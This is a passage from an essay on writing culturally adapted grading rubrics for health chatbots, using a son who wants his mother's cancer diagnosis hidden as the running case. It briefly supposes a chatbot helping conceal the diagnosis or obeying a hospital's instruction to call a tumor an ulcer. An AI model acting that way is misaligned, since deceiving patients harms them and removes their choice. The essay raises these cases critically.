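This design may also teach a model to recommend asking the mother even when her son has already reported what she said. A grader that scores a single reply can also credit the question without checking what the model would do with the answer. To teach a model to use the answer, a developer would need several versions of the conversation. If the mother has asked for the truth, the criteria would reward helping the son tell her. If she has left medical matters to him, they would reward helping him speak with her doctors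 on her behalf. They would reward advice on finding out her wishes only if she has said nothing. The models in CCBENCH mostly failed to use the preferences that patients had revealed, so using the answer may be harder to teach than asking for it.

### How JHealthBench-L adapted its criteria

A developer that wants local criteria needs a procedure for writing them, and Hisada and colleagues document theirs in detail. It has four steps.

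1. Drafting: GPT-5.5 received each conversation with its criteria and a plain translation. It searched for Japanese sources, such as government pages, medical societies' guidelines and package inserts, then proposed a version of every criterion with reasons and citations. It had to leave the points alone and could not add, delete, merge or split criteria. If a criterion seemed to need that, the model had to flag it for a person.
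2. Specialist revision: One physician compared the original, the translation and the draft. For each criterion, the physician kept the translation, accepted the draft, rewrote it or deleted it, and could also change the points.
3. Independent review: Two other physicians checked every criterion without knowing whether the wording came from the translation, the model or their colleague.
4. Adjudication: The research team, which included physicians, settled the reviewers' objections.

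The specialists accepted the model's draft for 80.7% of the 1,030 criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4%. Both reviewers then approved 93.6% of the criteria they checked. They objected to 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 14.1% of the plain translations.

These figures show that a model can do most of the routine work, but they don't show that physicians would have written the same criteria themselves, because the specialists were shown finished drafts, which are easier to accept than to write. One weakness of the model was its tendency to add conditions, which made its substantive edits about 15% longer than the translations, while physicians did the pruning and reweighting. Reviewers found five criteria that looked Japanese but still carried foreign assumptions. One kind of error was naming a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

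A disclosure criterion could have the same flaw. "Recommends telling the mother at a family meeting" seems adapted to a family-centered culture but is still based on the assumption that someone should tell her.

The procedure would be much less reliable for the son's request, because it depends on sources that settle the matter. A search for Japanese authority on disclosure could find both the 1998 guidelines, which recommend telling patients directly, and the 2002 ruling, which lets a doctor discuss with the family whether to tell the patient. The model could cite either one accurately, but the citation would make a contested choice look settled.

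The review steps have a similar limit. Reviewers objected to 65 criteria, and in nearly every case only one of the two did. One careful reader is enough to identify a wrong dose, but an objection to a disclosure criterion might show only that two Japanese doctors have different norms. The research team would then have to pick one, which would settle the text without giving the overruled physician a reason to accept it.

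Hisada and colleagues chose not to have several physicians write criteria independently, because that costs more and can leave contradictions in the rubric. But a developer needs independent opinions when norms are disputed. Before seeing any draft, each physician could write down who should hear the diagnosis and who should decide. If nearly all agreed, the rest of the procedure could go ahead. If they were divided, the developer could use a criterion about the patient's wishes instead of choosing one side. Patients could also answer the same questions.

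### Criteria from patients and communities

People other than physicians helped write Samiksha, an Indian test of health chatbots. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*) interviewed five civil-society organizations that work on health. Fifteen paid speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and 23 speakers rated the answers of three models. The researchers wrote no reference answers, partly because they thought a single correct answer would bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid.

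This approach raises situations that a panel of doctors might overlook. In one example question, based on the researchers' interviews, a user can't speak freely with a gynecologist "because she tells my mother everything". This user wants her medical information kept from her family, whereas the son wants the family to withhold information from the patient. A rubric that rewarded "involving the family" because the user is Indian would reward responses that go against her wishes.

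The organizations wanted chatbots to ask first for missing details and to consider the user's family. They disagreed about candor. One favored a reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic answer that also directs the user to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. This disagreement resembles the dispute over truth-telling, and it arose among just five organizations in one country.

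The final rating criteria were much more general: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. Raters could consider the family under "helpfulness", but nothing required them to. Consulting a community therefore doesn't guarantee that its norms reach the rubric, because someone still has to summarize what people said. The participants also represented only part of the community. Those who wrote the questions were between 19 and 36 and regularly used chatbots, so they are a poor guide to what a 74-year-old with cancer wants. They found accuracy hard to judge, which is a good reason to leave judgments about drug doses to physicians.

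Automatic grading would weaken the community's influence further. Hamna and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rate the same answers as the human raters. Each model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.40 between the two models (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Both models rated nearly everything highly, which can itself lower a correlation. But training depends on differences in ratings, so if a grader barely distinguishes between answers, a model trained on its ratings would learn little of what the community prefers. Newer graders may do better, and a developer could check by comparing their ratings with those of local raters before training.

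### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Some researchers would rather have one model handle many values than write a rubric for each group. They call this pluralistic alignment, and it takes three forms. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable views in its answer. A steerable model adopts a particular view on request. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

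Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, tested all three with EthosAgents, a method that requires no further training. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 generates six characters, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective well-being and reasons as a utilitarian. A smaller model comments on the question as each character. The main model then summarizes the comments, answers from the most relevant one, or combines the probabilities each character would give the possible answers.

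The researchers used VITAL, an English-language collection of 13,601 value-laden health situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. For Overton answers, a program measured what share of the relevant values each answer covered.

| Main model | Values covered, plain model | Values covered, EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 42.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 25.4% |
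| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 30.2% |

EthosAgents helped five of the seven models and made the other two worse. Even the best result left out more than half of the values. With only one character, Qwen2.5-7B covered 38.0%, so nearly half of its gain did not depend on several points of view. The steerable results were better. EthosAgents was the most accurate method for almost every model, though it still missed the requested value about a third of the time or more. For every model, its distributional answers were closer to human opinion than those of the other methods. All the models are now old, and the study covered only English, so it is weak evidence about whether invented characters can represent other medical cultures.

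An Overton answer would tell the son that many doctors think his mother is entitled to the truth, that some families see it as their duty to bear the news, and that others would ask her. This could help him understand why her doctors might refuse. But he could choose the view he already holds, and Zhong and colleagues warn that people may use such answers selectively to justify harm. Presenting several views also doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the message that hides the news.

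A steerable model would help a son hide his mother's diagnosis from her if he asked for advice based on the view that families should make medical decisions together. This serves the son, but his mother never got to choose that view. Steerability would suit her much better if she were the user, because she could ask for every detail or for no survival figures.

A distributional model would do worst. In the 2007 Chinese survey, 61% of cancer patients thought that a patient should know about a terminal illness. A model that matched this figure would advise 61% of sons to be open and 39% to conceal the illness, without knowing what each mother wanted. If the mothers' wishes split the same way, the advice would suit 52% of them (0.61² + 0.39²), whereas always advising openness would suit 61%. Matching the views of relatives, 34% of whom favored telling, would suit only 46%. Population figures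 are more useful as information for the son. The chatbot could tell him that in several surveys patients wanted the truth more often than relatives wanted them to have it, which is a reason to doubt his guess about his mother.

### Guessing the patient's culture

National rubrics, local conditions and steerable models all require information about the patient's background, which users often don't mention. The user's language is a poor substitute for this information. Most of HealthBench's questions are in English, but women in Mumbai can also use Myna Bolo, the chatbot that Dey and colleagues tested, in English. A system that chose its rubric by language could apply American criteria to the answers these women receive.

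A model could also look for other cues, such as a name, a food or a religious custom, but this risks stereotyping. Hamna and colleagues cite research in which outsiders were more likely than locals to accept exaggerated depictions of a region as representative. A developer in California might therefore approve a "Korean" answer because it defers heavily to the eldest son, while a Korean reader would find it a caricature.

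OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, now has guidance on using context, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it. In the son's case, the chatbot could treat a cue as a reason to ask a question. If he mentions that relatives usually meet to discuss important decisions, it could ask whether his mother takes part in those meetings and what she has said there about illness. It should not conclude that she wants them to decide without her.

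A rubric can deduct points from answers that infer the mother's wishes from her background alone. Developers could also test for this inference by sending the same message with a Korean, Nigerian or Irish name. The tone and examples may reasonably change, but if the advice on whether to tell her changes too, the model is probably treating the name as evidence of what she wants.

### What developers' own rules allow

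A rubric can also conflict with the rules a developer sets for its models. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Several of them apply to the son's request, and they support different responses. Faithfulness to human intent favors giving him the help he asked for. Care includes attending to the people affected, including his mother. Care also includes following relevant social and professional norms, but doctors and families disagree about which norm applies. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the concealing message would weaken his mother's ability to do so.

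The honesty value does not clearly forbid drafting the message to the mother. As Newsroom America describes it, the value requires a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, but the message would be the son's statement. The better objections are that the message could harm her and would take away her choice. Honesty applies more directly if she asks the chatbot what her scan report means, or if a hospital offers the chatbot to patients and instructs it to call a tumor an ulcer. A national rubric that rewarded following that instruction would train the model against the developer's published values.

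The Spec also warns against paternalism. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model should instead raise information and consequences that the user may have overlooked. This advice partly fits the son's case, since he may not have considered that his mother could lose the chance to choose her treatment. But the passage concerns people's decisions about themselves, and the son is deciding for someone else, so a model that avoids being paternalistic toward him could help him make his mother's decision for her.

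A rule's level also matters, because a rule meant to protect the mother would do little for her if her son could override it. Mowshowitz reports that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, but root-level instructions, which rank highest, come only from the Spec itself.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. An emphasis on character may help a model with cases that no rule anticipated, but cultures can still differ on what good character requires. The son probably thinks a kind person would help him protect his mother, while an American doctor may think a kind person would refuse to lie to her.

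OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Someone still has to train that judgment, and a rubric is one way to do it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so its chatbot might not tell the son what OpenAI wants it to.

### A public record for disputed criteria

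Whichever design a developer chooses, outsiders can judge it better if they know who wrote the disputed criteria and why. The developer could publish a short record of this with each criterion. The record below is an invented example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Advises finding out how much the mother wants to know |
| Where it applies | Everywhere, unless the patient has already made her wishes clear |
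| Author | A physician who trained and practices in South Korea |
| Physicians' votes | 14 for, 6 against, with a breakdown by country |
| Patients' votes | 17 for, 3 against |
| Main dissent | The question itself may reveal the diagnosis |
| Points and reason | 6, because the other advice depends on her answer |
| Written and due for review | December 2026, December 2028 |

Knowing the reason for the points helps readers tell whether a developer weighed them carefully or used a default. Dates help people notice when a norm has changed. Hisada and colleagues recommend regular updates because Japan's guidelines and health policies change. Disclosure norms change too.

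Publishing physicians' votes would reveal disagreement that doesn't appear in the finished rubric, but not a norm that nearly all doctors share. In 1961, for example, most Chicago doctors surveyed opposed telling patients they had cancer, and a vote among patients probably would have exposed that norm when a vote among doctors would not.

Such records are feasible, at least on a small scale. Hisada and colleagues released the intermediate versions of every criterion in JHealthBench-L, along with the source of its wording and the physicians' reasons, but did not name the physicians. HealthBench has nearly 50 times as many criteria, but a developer could keep full records only for those about disclosure, family authority and other disputed topics. If a panel has only one doctor from a country, naming the country could identify that person, so the developer might have to report a region instead.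 Anonymous voting would also make it easier for doctors to admit norms they would hesitate to defend in public.

The best time to publish the records is before training, when a hospital or patients' group could object and the developer could still fix the problem by editing a sentence.
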